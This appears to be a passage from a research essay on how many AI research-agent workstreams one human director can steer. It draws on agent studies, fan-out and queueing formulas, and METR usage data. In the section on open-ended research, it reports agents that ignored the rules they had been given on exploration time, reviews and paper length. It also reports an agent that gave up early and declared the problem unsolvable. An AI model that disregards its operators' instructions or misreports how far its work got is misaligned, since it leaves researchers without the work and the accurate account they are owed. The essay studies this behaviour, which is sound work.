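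Prescribing steps can also make agents' work easier to check. In the August study, Chen and colleagues had each agent follow a set loop in which it read the shared results, ranked a few candidate methods, wrote a description of the best one, got its code approved, trained the model and posted the score. The agent had to finish the description before it saw any result, so it could not invent a rationale afterwards, and a person could later read what the agent had tried and why. Nobody has measured how much this loop lowered performance. A director might reasonably accept some loss for steps that make the work checkable, but avoid steps that only tell an agent how to think.

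### Thirty human ideas

The ready-made ideas in the April study came from Claude, so their failure is weak evidence about ideas from experienced people. In the August study, 28 researchers supplied 30 ideas. Each had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year (2.5 years on average) and had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. They picked the failure they felt most confident about and designed a training method for it. They could use AI assistants to find papers and write up the proposal, but the concept had to be their own.

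Chen and colleagues first used the ideas as a baseline. They implemented each one as written, trained the model with three random seeds, and scored it the same way as the agents' methods. On average, the agents' best method passed the best human idea after 6.4 hours.

The 6.4-hour figure includes some easy wins. On three of the seven failures the researchers worked on, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero, so the agents had little to beat. On the other four, the agents needed 8.6 hours on average. A score of zero does not mean an idea was bad, because an idea scores zero if even one benchmark fails to improve. One researcher's proposal for reducing deception described its settings as "starting values to tune", but the researcher never got to tune them.

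To test how much the human ideas helped when agents could refine them, Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs, each from one of those ideas. They told the agents to implement the idea faithfully, then improve it, and to abandon it only if another approach was clearly better after a fair trial. They compared these runs with 30 others on the same failures and models in which the agents chose their own starting point. The two groups' final results were about the same.

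Chen and colleagues also tested whether giving a team several ideas would help more than giving it one. On jailbreaks, they ran three kinds of five-agent team seven times each. In one kind the agents had no human idea, in another they all shared one, and in the third each had a different one. The average scores were too close to separate, although the teams without human ideas finished slightly ahead. The researchers measured the diversity of methods as the entropy over eight families of method, within a moving window of eleven methods, which gives a maximum of 3 bits. Teams with five different ideas started at 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and by the second half of the run all three kinds of team were near 0.4 bits.

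Chen and colleagues conclude that current agents may not need guidance from experienced researchers to find good methods for this kind of problem, though they add that their volunteers may not represent the strongest researchers. The researchers received $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200, more than the model fees for a whole run. On a well-studied failure with a good score, spending a day writing out an idea appears to add nothing the agents would not find anyway.

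### Why both studies can be right

In the April study, each agent got a different vague direction, while in the August study, agents got a complete method. In the April development logs, complete methods already seemed to do worse than vague directions, so it is not surprising that they did not help in August. The two results would conflict only if vague directions had also failed to help in August, and nobody tried them then.

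The tasks differed as well. Weak-to-strong supervision is an open problem on which most published methods recovered only about a fifth of the gap. Sycophancy and jailbreaks have a large literature, and before each August run, four agents surveyed it and wrote a summary for the others. That summary may have directed the agents as much as a human idea would have. On sycophancy, 98 percent of the proposed methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, in line with a well-known paper. On power seeking, 95 percent used preference optimization, which trains a model to favor one of two answers. Concentrating on one family of methods may do little harm when the literature already suggests one that works. Across the ten failures, how widely the agents explored did not correlate with how well they scored.

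Chen and colleagues have a little evidence that the survey helped. Among agents working on sycophancy without internet access, those with the survey closed 29.4 percent of the gap and those without it closed 20.7 percent. But each figure comes from a single run, and Chen and colleagues say repeated runs vary by more than the difference between the two.

The April agents also ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, while the August agents ran on Opus 4.8, which may choose better starting points. Luck could also have affected the April comparison, which involved only two teams, while the August one involved 60 runs. Running Opus 4.8 on the April task, with and without directions, would be the simplest way to separate these explanations, but no one has done so.

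Neither study tested a director who watches a run and changes its course. *Pando* (2026), a project on interpretability (the study of how a model works internally), offers one example. It logged all 22 messages that the researchers sent to a research agent over 25.5 hours, and only three suggested a research direction. Nearly four hours in, when the agent was making only small adjustments, the researchers told it to try radical approaches, and it came up with a new kind of method that ended the plateau. When they urged it to test a particular technique that it had considered and set aside, the technique did not help, as the agent had expected. This was one agent on one project, and the same researchers decided which messages had mattered. Still, it fits the April pattern, in which a push toward variety helped more than a specific suggestion.

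A director can also build that push into the rules. In two extra runs, Chen and colleagues allowed agents to train a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The winning methods were more novel than the human ideas, and on the benchmarks they matched or beat the methods found without the rule. In Petri's audits, the novel method for power seeking was much safer than the usual one, but the novel method for sycophancy was worse. The rule takes the director almost no effort, but the methods it produces need a separate test.

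### When no score settles the question

All of this evidence comes from tasks where agents could work to raise a score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks without one. It used the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when a model for tabular data receives data unlike what it was designed for. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model calls and access to GPUs. The researchers who had submitted the papers wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches, then graded the results as conference reviewers would.

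They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled all the engineering without help, including literature reviews, hundreds of experiments and repairs to broken computing environments. Their first hypotheses resembled the authors' early ideas, so the agents had a sensible starting direction.

The agents ran into trouble when their first results were disappointing. They tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or synthetic datasets and dropped them when those tests failed. The agent working on personas had planned 36 to 48 hours of exploration but stopped after five. The other agent rejected six approaches in its first fourteen hours. With more than 100 hours left, it decided that no solution was possible and wrote a paper saying so. Both agents had AI reviewers, which made many of the same objections as the human graders did later. Over about fifteen rounds,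 the agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, and the agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats.

Written rules did little to prevent this. Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents how long to explore, how often to seek reviews and how long the paper could be. The agents acknowledged the rules early on and later ignored them. Prescribed workflows may therefore be unreliable in long runs, because an instruction given at the start may have little effect three days later. Rules work better when software enforces them. In the August study, the scoring program rejected any method whose code had not passed review. Kirgis and colleagues also blocked agents from writing the paper for the first 48 hours, but another AI agent could waive that restriction.

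The case studies do not show that more direction would have made the projects succeed, because no agent received more. They cover only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers and had themselves already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, which could have influenced the design. The agents also had to deliver a paper, so they could not report that they had found nothing. A rerun of the tables project, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different agent framework, failed in similar ways. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying hypotheses, and had little left to test the one it chose.

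The failures suggest that a director would have been most useful after the first few hours, when they could have pointed out that a failed test on a tiny dataset did not rule out the idea. A broad direction at the start, which helped in April, would have added little here.

Other comparisons of agents with human researchers also find that agents identify a reasonable problem more easily than a way to study it. Si, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?*, gave agents the references and general direction behind 152 prominent conference papers, asked for research ideas, and checked how much of the human paper's idea each proposal contained. Even the closest idea for each paper fully matched 42 percent of the points about the problem, 16 percent of those about the gap in earlier work, and 12 percent of those about the method. *IdeaTaste*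 (2026) also reports that agents given a direction often reach the problems and motivations in human papers but rarely the approaches or research plans.

These comparisons measure how closely an agent's method resembles the human one, not how good it is. A different method can be just as good, as some in the April study may have been. Si and colleagues also used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, so that the papers would not be in its training data. Their results are better read as a guide to where agents and directors will differ. A director who names only the topic is mostly telling the agents something they could have worked out.

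The co-improvement study by Li and colleagues, in which an agent built benchmarks for research skills, fits this reading. They conclude that people still play a pivotal role, particularly in forming the idea. A detailed specification with chosen sources did far more to make the benchmarks hard than a one-sentence statement of the subject. Because the agent received the detailed instructions and the sources together, the comparison cannot show which made the difference.

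Li and colleagues also tried giving direction mid-run. Their agent was building a test of whether models can fix bugs that make training worse without causing an error message. It had a detailed specification from the start, but after five rounds its own model still scored above 92, and revisions were not making the test much harder. They then split the run into two copies. One continued alone, and the other received three instructions from a person: give the model being tested a job that takes several hours, build the task from complete files instead of excerpts, and grade a repair by whether the program behaves correctly. The final score was 64.2 with these instructions and 88.1 without them. On a model outside the loop, the scores were 48.8 and 83.8. The gap is large, though it comes from a single split on a ten-task benchmark.

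Specific direction helped here, whereas specific ideas had done harm in April and had not helped in August. The difference is probably that this direction contained knowledge the agents lacked. The April ideas came from the same kind of model that would carry them out, so they contained little the agents did not already know. In August, the agents could correct themselves using the literature and a score. The agent building the benchmark could see that its test was too easy, but the score did not show what would make a debugging task realistic, which the person who wrote the three instructions knew.

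At the far end, an agent receives only a field of study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that formed its own questions and completed five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers favorable or borderline for a workshop but not good enough for a main conference, and rated their novelty low. Nobody checked those ratings against human decisions. In trial runs, changing the one or two sentences that named the research area changed the kind of research the agent produced. A director who gives only a goal is therefore still steering the research, and may not notice how much depends on the wording.

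### Who picks the better next step

Directors could stop intervening if agents already made better decisions than researchers during a project. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* makes the most direct comparison. Anthropic examined sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which a researcher had taken a detour that brought no benefit for a while. It showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better suggestion. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 percent of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview won 64 percent.

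These figures are hard to use because the researcher is known to have chosen badly at all 129 moments, so the models' suggestions were being compared only with poor choices. Anthropic acknowledges this and presents the test as a way to compare models over time. It also ran the test on 127 moments when the researcher's next move had been strong. That sample is skewed in the opposite direction, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time.

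How often a model would win across an ordinary week depends on how often the researcher's move is weak. Suppose the model wins 64 percent of the time when the researcher's move is weak and 20 percent when it is strong, and that every move is one or the other. If a share *w* of moves are weak, the model wins 0.64*w* + 0.20(1 − *w*) of the time, which exceeds one half only when *w* is above about 68 percent. Few competent researchers make weak moves that often, so on these numbers the director should keep making most of the decisions.

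Even this estimate relies on a questionable judge. The judge could see where the researcher's choice had led, but nobody had tried the model's alternative, and a plausible untried suggestion can easily look better than one that visibly failed. The comparison is also about next steps within a session, so it has little bearing on which question to study. A director who suspects that a project has gone off course could still ask a fresh agent to read the work so far and suggest what to do next. This takes a few minutes, and the suggestion is most likely to be useful when the director is already stuck.

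### Matching direction to the question

Direction seems to help when it gives the agents something they cannot get from their own knowledge, the literature or the score. This can be as little as a reason for identical agents to work on different things, or as much as a detailed account of what a realistic test would involve when they are building a new evaluation.

| Kind of question | What the director should supply | Signs that the amount is wrong |
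|---|---|---|
| Trusted score and a large literature, such as reducing sycophancy | The brief and a literature survey, with no specific ideas | The score stalls while every new method comes from one family |
| Trusted score but few methods that work, such as weak-to-strong supervision | A different broad direction for each agent, and permission to leave it | Agents drift to the same method, or keep at an assigned direction after clear failures |
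| Known topic but no good measure yet, such as a benchmark for a new failure | A detailed specification, source material, and corrections after the first rounds | Strong models score near the maximum, and revisions do not change that |
| Open question with no trusted score, such as whether a model hides its aims | The hypotheses, the evidence that would settle each one, and the decision to drop one | Agents abandon a hypothesis after one small test, or answer criticism by adding caveats |

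The evidence is strongest for the top row, where Chen and colleagues ran many teams, although it covers only seven failures. The second row relies on one pair of teams. The third applies results from a few benchmark-building runs to alignment failures, which may be harder to specify. The last is inferred from where two projects went wrong, and nobody has yet tested whether the research improves when a director steps in at those points.

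In the top two rows, the director gives nearly all the direction before the run starts, while in the bottom two the director has to keep reading and deciding as results arrive. A director will therefore run out of attention much sooner with several workstreams of the bottom kind than with the same number of the top kind.

A director who cannot tell which of the top two rows applies can test it by starting one team without directions and having a model label each proposed method by family, as in both Anthropic studies. After the first 20 or so methods, the director should check the labels and the score together. If the agents have crowded into one family but the score is still rising, the director should leave them alone. If the score has stalled, the director should give each agent a different direction and restart.

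## Calculating how many workstreams one director can steer

A workstream on an open question needs more of the director's attention than one with a trusted score and a good brief. Two measurements give a first estimate of how much more. Neglect time is how long a workstream runs usefully before it needs the director again. Interaction time is how long one check-in takes, during which the director recalls where the work stood, reads what the agent has done since, and tells it what to do next.

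Robotics researchers introduced both measurements in the early 2000s to work out how many robots one person could operate. Their robots searched mazes and buildings, which is very different from alignment research, but the arithmetic applies to any workers that run alone for a while and then need the same person's attention. All durations in the worked examples are illustrative.

### The fan-out formula

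Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, start from the share of a person's time that one robot takes. The robot alternates between running alone and getting attention, so the share is:

attention share = interaction time / (neglect time + interaction time)

A robot that takes a sixth of someone's time leaves room for five more. The number of robots that would fill the whole day is therefore one divided by the share, which Olsen and Goodrich call fan-out:

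N = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time

Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005) reach the same formula in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*. They count how many interactions fit into the time a robot can be left alone, then add one for the robot the operator has just left.

Suppose a workstream runs usefully for 100 minutes between check-ins and each check-in takes 20. Then one director can steer N = 120/20 = 6 workstreams. But the 20 minutes may cover only reading the latest results and writing instructions. If the director also needs 10 minutes each time to recall the hypotheses and what went wrong last time, N = 130/30, or about 4. An open question might need an hour per check-in, because the director has to decide whether a disappointing result counts against the hypothesis. Then, with the same 100-minute run, N = 160/60, which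 is fewer than 3.

Olsen and Goodrich divide an interaction into choosing which robot needs attention, recovering its context, planning what it should do, and turning the plan into commands. They think recovering context is probably the largest limit on fan-out, however capable the robots are. They also report preliminary experiments suggesting that interaction takes more effort as the number of robots rises. The formula leaves this out because it uses a fixed interaction time. If each extra workstream made every check-in two minutes longer, the ceiling of 6 would drop to about 4.7.

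The formula also counts a robot as productive while its operator is attending to it. This is true of a car, which moves while someone steers it, but a research agent often stops working while the director reads its report. In *Fan-out*, Olsen and Wood correct for this with an overlap term, the fraction of the interaction during which the robot is also working. Fan-out then equals neglect time divided by interaction time, plus the overlap. For an agent that stops during check-ins, the overlap is zero, so the fan-out in the first example is 5. The director can look after six workstreams, but at most five run at any moment.

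### Workstreams that wait their turn

Six workstreams fit only if each one needs attention just as the director finishes with the one before. Real agents need attention at irregular times. One crashes after ten minutes and another runs all afternoon. Three may need a decision at once after an hour in which none did, and the director's unused time in that hour is lost.

Queueing theory has a standard model of this situation, which textbooks usually describe as one repairer looking after several machines. It is called a finite-source queue because requests come only from a fixed number of machines, and a machine already waiting for repair cannot make another request. The simplest version assumes that neglect times and interaction times are exponentially distributed, so many are short, a few are very long, and the chance of one ending in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already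 lasted.

Let *k* be the number of workstreams that need the director right now, including the one in a check-in. Each of the other N − *k* workstreams comes to need attention at an average rate of once per neglect time, and the director finishes check-ins at a rate of one per interaction time. Over a long period, *k* must go up by one as often as it comes back down, which gives:

P(*k* + 1) = P(*k*) × (N − *k*) × interaction time / neglect time

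With three workstreams and the first set of figures, the ratio of interaction to neglect time is 0.2, so the multipliers are 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. The situation where no workstream needs the director has a weight of 1. Applying the multipliers in turn gives weights of 0.6, 0.24 and 0.048 for the situations where one, two and three workstreams need attention. The weights add up to 1.888, so the director is free 1/1.888, or 53 percent, of the time and busy 47 percent.

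The average wait follows from the busy share. A director who is busy 47 percent of the time with 20-minute check-ins finishes one about every 43 minutes, so each of the three workstreams gets one about every 128 minutes. The workstream runs for 100 of those minutes and spends 20 in the check-in. It spends the remaining 8 waiting:

mean wait = N × interaction time / busy share − neglect time − interaction time

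The same calculation for larger numbers gives these illustrative results:

| Workstreams | Director's time spent in check-ins | Mean wait before each check-in | Workstreams running at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 47% | 8 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 13 minutes | 3.0 |
| 6 | 81% | 28 minutes | 4.0 |
| 10 | 98% | 84 minutes | 4.9 |

At the fan-out of 6, a workstream waits longer for a check-in than the check-in takes. Adding four more workstreams triples the wait and leaves the director almost no free time, but raises the number of workstreams running by less than one. Based on the table, a director who needs half the day for choosing questions and reviewing finished results should stop at three workstreams.

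How long a workstream waits for the director depends on how much check-ins vary in length, as well as on their average length. *Queue & AI* (2026) shows the same effect in a model of an organization where people review drafts written by AI. Tasks in that model keep arriving from outside, so the line can grow without limit, whereas a director's line can never be longer than the number of workstreams. If every check-in took exactly 20 minutes, the mean wait would fall from 28 minutes to 21 with six workstreams, and from 13 to 8 with four. A director can get some of this benefit by ending a check-in that overruns and setting aside a separate hour for the problem. Cutting short the reading would be a mistake, because an error missed in review can come back as rework, as it does in *Queue & AI*.

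### Waits that nobody notices

The queue calculation assumes that the director knows at once when a workstream needs attention. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, dropped that assumption. They added waiting time to the fan-out formula:

N = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

Their measure of waiting time includes time in the queue and time when a drone needs help but the operator hasn't noticed. They measured both with 12 people, each supervising four simulated drones on a mission against air defenses. Queueing delays averaged 35 seconds, and delays from not noticing averaged 264 seconds, more than seven times as long. Counting the delays lowered the estimated capacity by 36 to 67 percent, depending on how much the software helped. Only three people used each version of the software, so the percentages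 are rough.

Even the version that armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator objected lost 36 percent. The operators who struggled most had software that flagged future busy periods and suggested schedule changes. They spent so long improving the schedule that they lost track of the drones. A director who keeps rearranging a dashboard of agents could make the same mistake.

If an agent stops at ten o'clock with a question and the director doesn't notice until noon, an alert would have prevented the delay. An agent that has spent three hours training on the wrong data also needs the director, but it won't send an alert because it doesn't know the data is wrong.

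A director can look underused when workstreams wait unnoticed. Suppose the director takes 30 minutes to notice when any of four workstreams needs attention. In the queue model, the average number running usefully falls from 3.0 to 2.5. The share of time the director is busy also falls, from 60 to 50 percent, because the workstreams need attention less often. A director who goes by how busy the day feels would be tempted to start a fifth workstream, when it would be better to check on the existing four.

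The Cummings and Mitchell formula can also show how many workstreams are too many, if the waiting time comes from the queue. With four workstreams the mean wait is 13 minutes, and the formula gives a limit of 100/33 + 1, or about 4. With five the mean wait is 20 minutes and the limit falls to 3.5, so five is more than the formula allows. The formula is strict because it counts each minute a workstream waits as a minute of the director's time.

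Cummings and Mitchell also cite several studies in which operators who were busy more than 70 percent of the time performed significantly worse. In all three of the earlier examples, the 70 percent limit and the formula give the same answer:

| Length of check-in | Fan-out | Most workstreams within both limits | Director's time in check-ins | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 6.0 | 4 | 60% | 13 minutes |
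| 30 minutes | 4.3 | 3 | 62% | 16 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 2.7 | 2 | 66% | 23 minutes |

Both limits come from people controlling vehicles in real time, where a late response can lose the vehicle. A late response to a research agent usually leaves the agent idle, so a director might tolerate longer waits. It is less clear that a director can tolerate being busier, since judging a research result is probably harder than rerouting a drone.

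### Amdahl's law and faster agents

The formula implies that a director can run fewer workstreams when agents are faster. If agents do the same work in half the time, they need the next decision after 50 minutes instead of 100, and fan-out falls from 6 to 3.5. Conversely, Olsen and Goodrich noticed that slowing a robot down increases its neglect time, but also makes it worse at any job where speed matters.

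The number of workstreams is a poor measure of output. With 20-minute check-ins, a director can hold at most 24 in an eight-hour day, no matter how many agents are working or how fast they are. Faster agents shorten the wait between check-ins, so each project finishes sooner. But once the day is full of check-ins, the director has to spend less time on each project to finish more of them a day, through either fewer or shorter check-ins.

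Amdahl's law, a rule from computer science, gives the limit for a single project. It says how much faster a program runs when only part of it can be sped up. If a share *s* of the work cannot be sped up and the rest becomes *k* times faster, then:

speedup = 1 / (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

Osmani (2026), in *The Orchestration Tax is You*, applies the law to people who direct coding agents. The share that cannot be sped up is the person's judgment, and more agents only lengthen the line of work waiting for it. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours and 10 of them were judgment:

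| Speed of agents on the other 90 hours | Hours for the whole project | Speedup | Fan-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as a person | 100 | 1 | 10 |
| 10 times faster | 19 | 5.3 | 1.9 |
| 100 times faster | 10.9 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| No time at all | 10 | 10 | 1 |

The 10 hours of judgment limit the speedup to a factor of ten, and the same limit applies to the number of projects a director can finish. The fan-out column is the project's total hours divided by its hours of judgment. It falls toward 1 as the agents speed up, because judgment then takes up nearly all of the project's time. A director with very fast agents would do better to work on one question at a time, except when a long training run leaves nothing to decide.

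The law assumes that better agents do not reduce the judgment a project needs. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) defends a version of this assumption. In its model, the human effort needed to specify the work, check it and correct errors stays roughly proportional to the size of the task even as agents improve. The model is based on practitioners' accounts of their work, mostly in coding, and is not a measurement.

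The assumption that human effort grows with the task seems too pessimistic for work like Anthropic's August 2026 study, where agents could try 150 or 300 methods on the same set of benchmarks. Human effort probably does grow when each result raises a new question for the director, as in open-ended work. Directors may also judge results faster if agents present evidence in a form that is easier to assess.

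### Estimating the inputs from a week's log

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time in advance by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal and timing how long it ran before it got stuck. These estimates were consistently too long because people stepped in when they saw trouble ahead, and because they did not trust the robot and set nearer goals than it could have handled. Olsen and Wood got better results by timing real use, from one command until the robot stopped making progress or received another command.

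A director can do something similar by writing down a few times for every check-in over a week. For one check-in, the log might read:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9:00 | The director sends instructions |
| 10:40 | The agent takes its last useful step, as the director judges later from the transcript |
| 11:10 | The agent stops and reports |
| 11:20 | The director opens the report |
| 11:50 | The director sends the next instructions |

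Neglect time is 100 minutes, from 9:00 to 10:40. The agent then wasted 30 minutes and waited 10 more before a 30-minute check-in. A director who recorded only the messages would count all 140 minutes before the check-in as neglect time and calculate a fan-out of 5.7 instead of the correct 4.3. The 10:40 entry takes the most effort to record, because someone has to read back through the transcript to find where the work stopped being useful. Without it, an agent that goes wrong unnoticed will seem able to work alone for longer than it can.

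One week of data gives only a rough estimate. In the queue example, a director with four workstreams holds about 72 check-ins in a five-day week, or 18 per workstream. If the durations vary as much as the exponential model assumes, an average over 18 has a standard error of about a quarter of the mean. If the measured neglect time is 100 minutes, the true average could easily be 76 or 124, which with 20-minute check-ins gives a fan-out from about 5 to 7. Pooling data from similar workstreams narrows the range.

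Directors can easily undercount the attention they spend, so the interaction times need a separate check. Olsen and Wood gave people more robots than they could use, counted how many were active at regular intervals, and divided the average activity time by that count. A director could do the same on a day when workstreams are always waiting, by noting every half hour how many are making useful progress. If workstreams run for 100 minutes at a stretch and 2.5 are running on average, each check-in takes 100/2.5 = 40 minutes. If the director logged only 30, the other 10 minutes per check-in went to something unrecorded, such as deciding which agent to look at next. The method does not work on a quiet day, when the count is limited by the number of workstreams rather than by the director's attention.

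The log also records the director's habits. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes how long a robot can work by itself from how long a person thinks it can. The two most common fan-out models do not make this distinction, and in the study both predicted that people could manage more robots than they did. The less accurate a person's estimate was, the further the number of robots they managed fell below what was possible.

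For example, suppose agents can run usefully for five hours but the director checks them every hour. If each check-in takes 20 minutes, the director can steer 4 workstreams, but could steer 16 by checking every five hours. If the director expects five useful hours and the agents manage only one, most of the running time is wasted. The only way to find out how long agents can run usefully is to leave a low-stakes workstream alone for longer than feels comfortable, then read the transcript to find where it went wrong.

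The definition of a workstream also affects the log. *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (Perkins, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, reports that one person can handle far more robots by instructing them as a group, but sees less of what each robot is doing and has less control over it. Nine agents that share a question and a score can count as one workstream in the log if one check-in covers them all. If the director reads nine separate transcripts, the interaction time should include all nine.

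### Why a time horizon is not a neglect time

A published figure such as METR's time horizon can't replace the log, because a time horizon counts hours of skilled human work, while neglect time is in hours on the clock. A task that takes a person 16 hours might take an agent two, after which the agent has nothing to do. Conversely, setting up a training run might take a person an hour, but the run might then keep the workstream going all night.

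A director who gave every agent a task exactly as long as its horizon should expect half the tasks to fail, and would not know when each had gone wrong. Neglect time depends on how much failure the director will accept. Crandall and colleagues have the designer choose a minimum level of performance, and neglect time ends when the robot's expected performance drops below it. A higher minimum therefore means a shorter neglect time. One director may leave an agent alone for a day on a rough literature survey but only an hour on an experiment that will support a safety claim.

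A time horizon also doesn't measure how long the director takes to understand what the agent did, which is the other quantity in the formula. If the agents' time horizon doubles, the director has a reason to measure again, but not to double the number of workstreams.

### Unequal workstreams, drift and tired judgment

The fan-out formula applies to identical workstreams, and few directors have those. For a mixed team, Crandall and colleagues check whether each robot can be left alone long enough for the operator to deal with all the others. Take three workstreams:

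| Workstream | Neglect time | Interaction time | Share of the director's time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy, with a trusted score | 300 minutes | 20 minutes | 6% |
| Weak-to-strong supervision | 100 minutes | 20 minutes | 17% |
| Whether a model hides its aims | 45 minutes | 60 minutes | 57% |

The team passes the test. The third workstream is the tightest case, but its 45 minutes are enough for the 40 that the other two need in total. Adding a second workstream on hidden aims would require another 60 minutes, and the team would fail.

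Averaging the three workstreams hides this. Their mean neglect time is 148 minutes and their mean interaction time is 33, which gives a fan-out of 5.4 and seems to leave room for two more. But even adding a second copy of each of the two easy workstreams would bring the total to 103 percent of the director's time. It is safer to add up each workstream's share of that time and keep the total well below 100 percent because of the queue.

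The queue model also assumes that a waiting workstream stops. Some agents continue on a guess, which gives the director more to read and perhaps to undo. Suppose every minute of waiting adds 15 seconds to the next check-in. If we use average waits, check-ins with four workstreams settle at about 25 minutes, and the director is busy 69 percent of the time. With five, check-ins grow to about 34 minutes, and the director is busy 89 percent of the time. With six, check-ins never settle, because longer check-ins cause longer waits, which make the check-ins longer still, and the director falls further behind all day. A real director would drop a workstream or read less carefully. If check-ins get longer through the week while the number of workstreams stays the same, this feedback loop may be the cause.

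Agents can also work while they wait for an answer. *When Should AI Agents Ask* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one person who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks some piece of information can search for it, ask the person, or do the parts of its task that don't depend on it. In the model, an agent with plenty of other work can be better off asking earlier, because the answer may arrive while it is still busy. A director could tell agents in the brief to raise a question as soon as they see it coming and to say what they will do in the meantime. With six workstreams and a mean wait of 28 minutes, a question raised half an hour early would often cause no idle time.

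Wang and colleagues prove that scoring each task by itself doesn't work for deciding which question the director should answer first, because the best choice depends on the other tasks in the queue. Their method estimates how much the tasks in each pair delay each other. In simulated cases, it cut total cost by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three common rules. The model assumes that the person's answers are always correct and that the agents know how likely a search is to succeed. Neither assumption is safe in alignment research, and the first is the more serious problem because directors often have to answer before the evidence is clear.

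All these calculations count check-ins but don't measure how well the director decided in them. A director who cuts each check-in from 20 minutes to 10 raises the calculated fan-out from 6 to 11 and looks more productive by every number in the log. Osmani describes this happening when people try to overcome the limit by working harder. Their reviews get shallower, and eventually they accept an agent's work because they no longer have the attention to form their own opinion of it. From his own experience of software work, he estimates that the number of agents most people can review properly is in the low single digits.

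There is also some evidence for deliberately staying below the ceiling, as Whetten, Goodrich and Guo found signs in a simulation of several operators that they may be more effective when working below their maximum capacity. A director can usefully add a column to the log for the number of decisions that later had to change because the director missed something already in the agent's report. If that number is rising and check-ins are getting shorter, the director has too many workstreams, even if the formula allows more.

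## What has been measured when one person runs several agents

Osmani estimates from his own work that most people can properly review a low single-digit number of agents. Several organizations have since measured how many agents people run at once, how often they step in, and how tired they become. Most of this evidence is about software engineers, and nearly all of it is based on counts of agents or sessions instead of workstreams. These counts can overstate a director's load, because nine agents on one question are one workstream, or understate it, because a workstream waiting for the director has no agent running.

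### Seven people at METR

The most detailed count comes from METR, the organization that publishes the time horizons. In February 2026 it analyzed 5,305 transcripts that seven of its technical staff had generated the month before with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. METR wanted a cheaper way to estimate how much AI speeds people up, since trials in which some people work without AI are becoming expensive. For each person and each day, it calculated:

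time savings factor = estimated time without AI / time spent with AI

A language model calculated the top number by estimating, from a compressed version of each transcript, how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the parts that succeeded. METR got the bottom number by adding up the ten-minute windows in which the person typed at least one message, counting each window once no matter how many agents the person messaged.

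METR then measured concurrency, the average number of agents running during the periods when at least one was. It counted the main agents, which a person starts directly, separately from subagents, which a main agent launches to do part of its task. The table lists the seven people in order of concurrency:

| Person | Main agents at once | Including subagents | Hours per day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
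|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 2.74 | 11.32 | 11.62 |
| B | 1.52 | 1.57 | 4.05 | 6.34 |
| C | 1.40 | 1.48 | 3.87 | 5.08 |
| F | 1.26 | 1.38 | 3.19 | 3.15 |
| E | 1.19 | 1.29 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| D | 1.17 | 1.25 | 1.98 | 3.90 |
| G | 1.05 | 1.07 | 1.26 | 2.11 |

Six of the seven had one agent running most of the time. Person A had organized his work around running several. He often kept ten or more terminal sessions open, switched frequently between projects, and wrote detailed plans and checking instructions in advance so that some agents could run alone for one to three hours or more. Even so, he averaged little more than two main agents running at once. That average may include unproductive time, because he sometimes used a loop that repeatedly feeds an agent the same instructions, and METR notes that such an agent can count as running while it achieves nothing.

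Despite long runs, the person with the most agents in the sample was typing to one or another of them nearly all day. At one ten-minute window per typed message, his 11.32 hours a day is about 68 windows, and he kept this up on 26 days of January.

The people who ran more agents also tended to have larger savings. METR believes that working this way may raise the savings substantially, but says its data cannot establish causation. One reason for caution is that ranking the seven people by hours gives the same order as ranking them by concurrency. Someone who uses the tool all day has more practice with it, probably has work that suits it, and has more occasions to open a second session. Concurrency also can't explain the whole difference between people. Person A ran 2.2 times as many main agents as person G but had 5.5 times the savings, so a gap of about 2.5 times would remain even if every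 extra agent had added as much as the first.

The estimated savings are probably too high. METR calls them a soft upper bound on how much more productive each person became. The model's estimates were usually within a factor of two or three of 34 human estimates, and mostly higher. METR also asked several staff members how much faster they had worked, and every answer was below the calculated figure. In one sample of eight finished pieces of work, the person said they would not have done 3.5 of them without AI, and those made up about 47 percent of the estimated time.

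For example, in one of person A's transcripts, he sent two messages asking an agent to evaluate 23 software tools against a specification. The model estimated that this would have taken an engineer 785 minutes, 196 times as long as he spent. Probably nobody would have spent 13 hours on that comparison. Likewise, a director's fifth workstream may address only the fifth most valuable question, in which case output measured in hours of work would rise faster than the value of the results.

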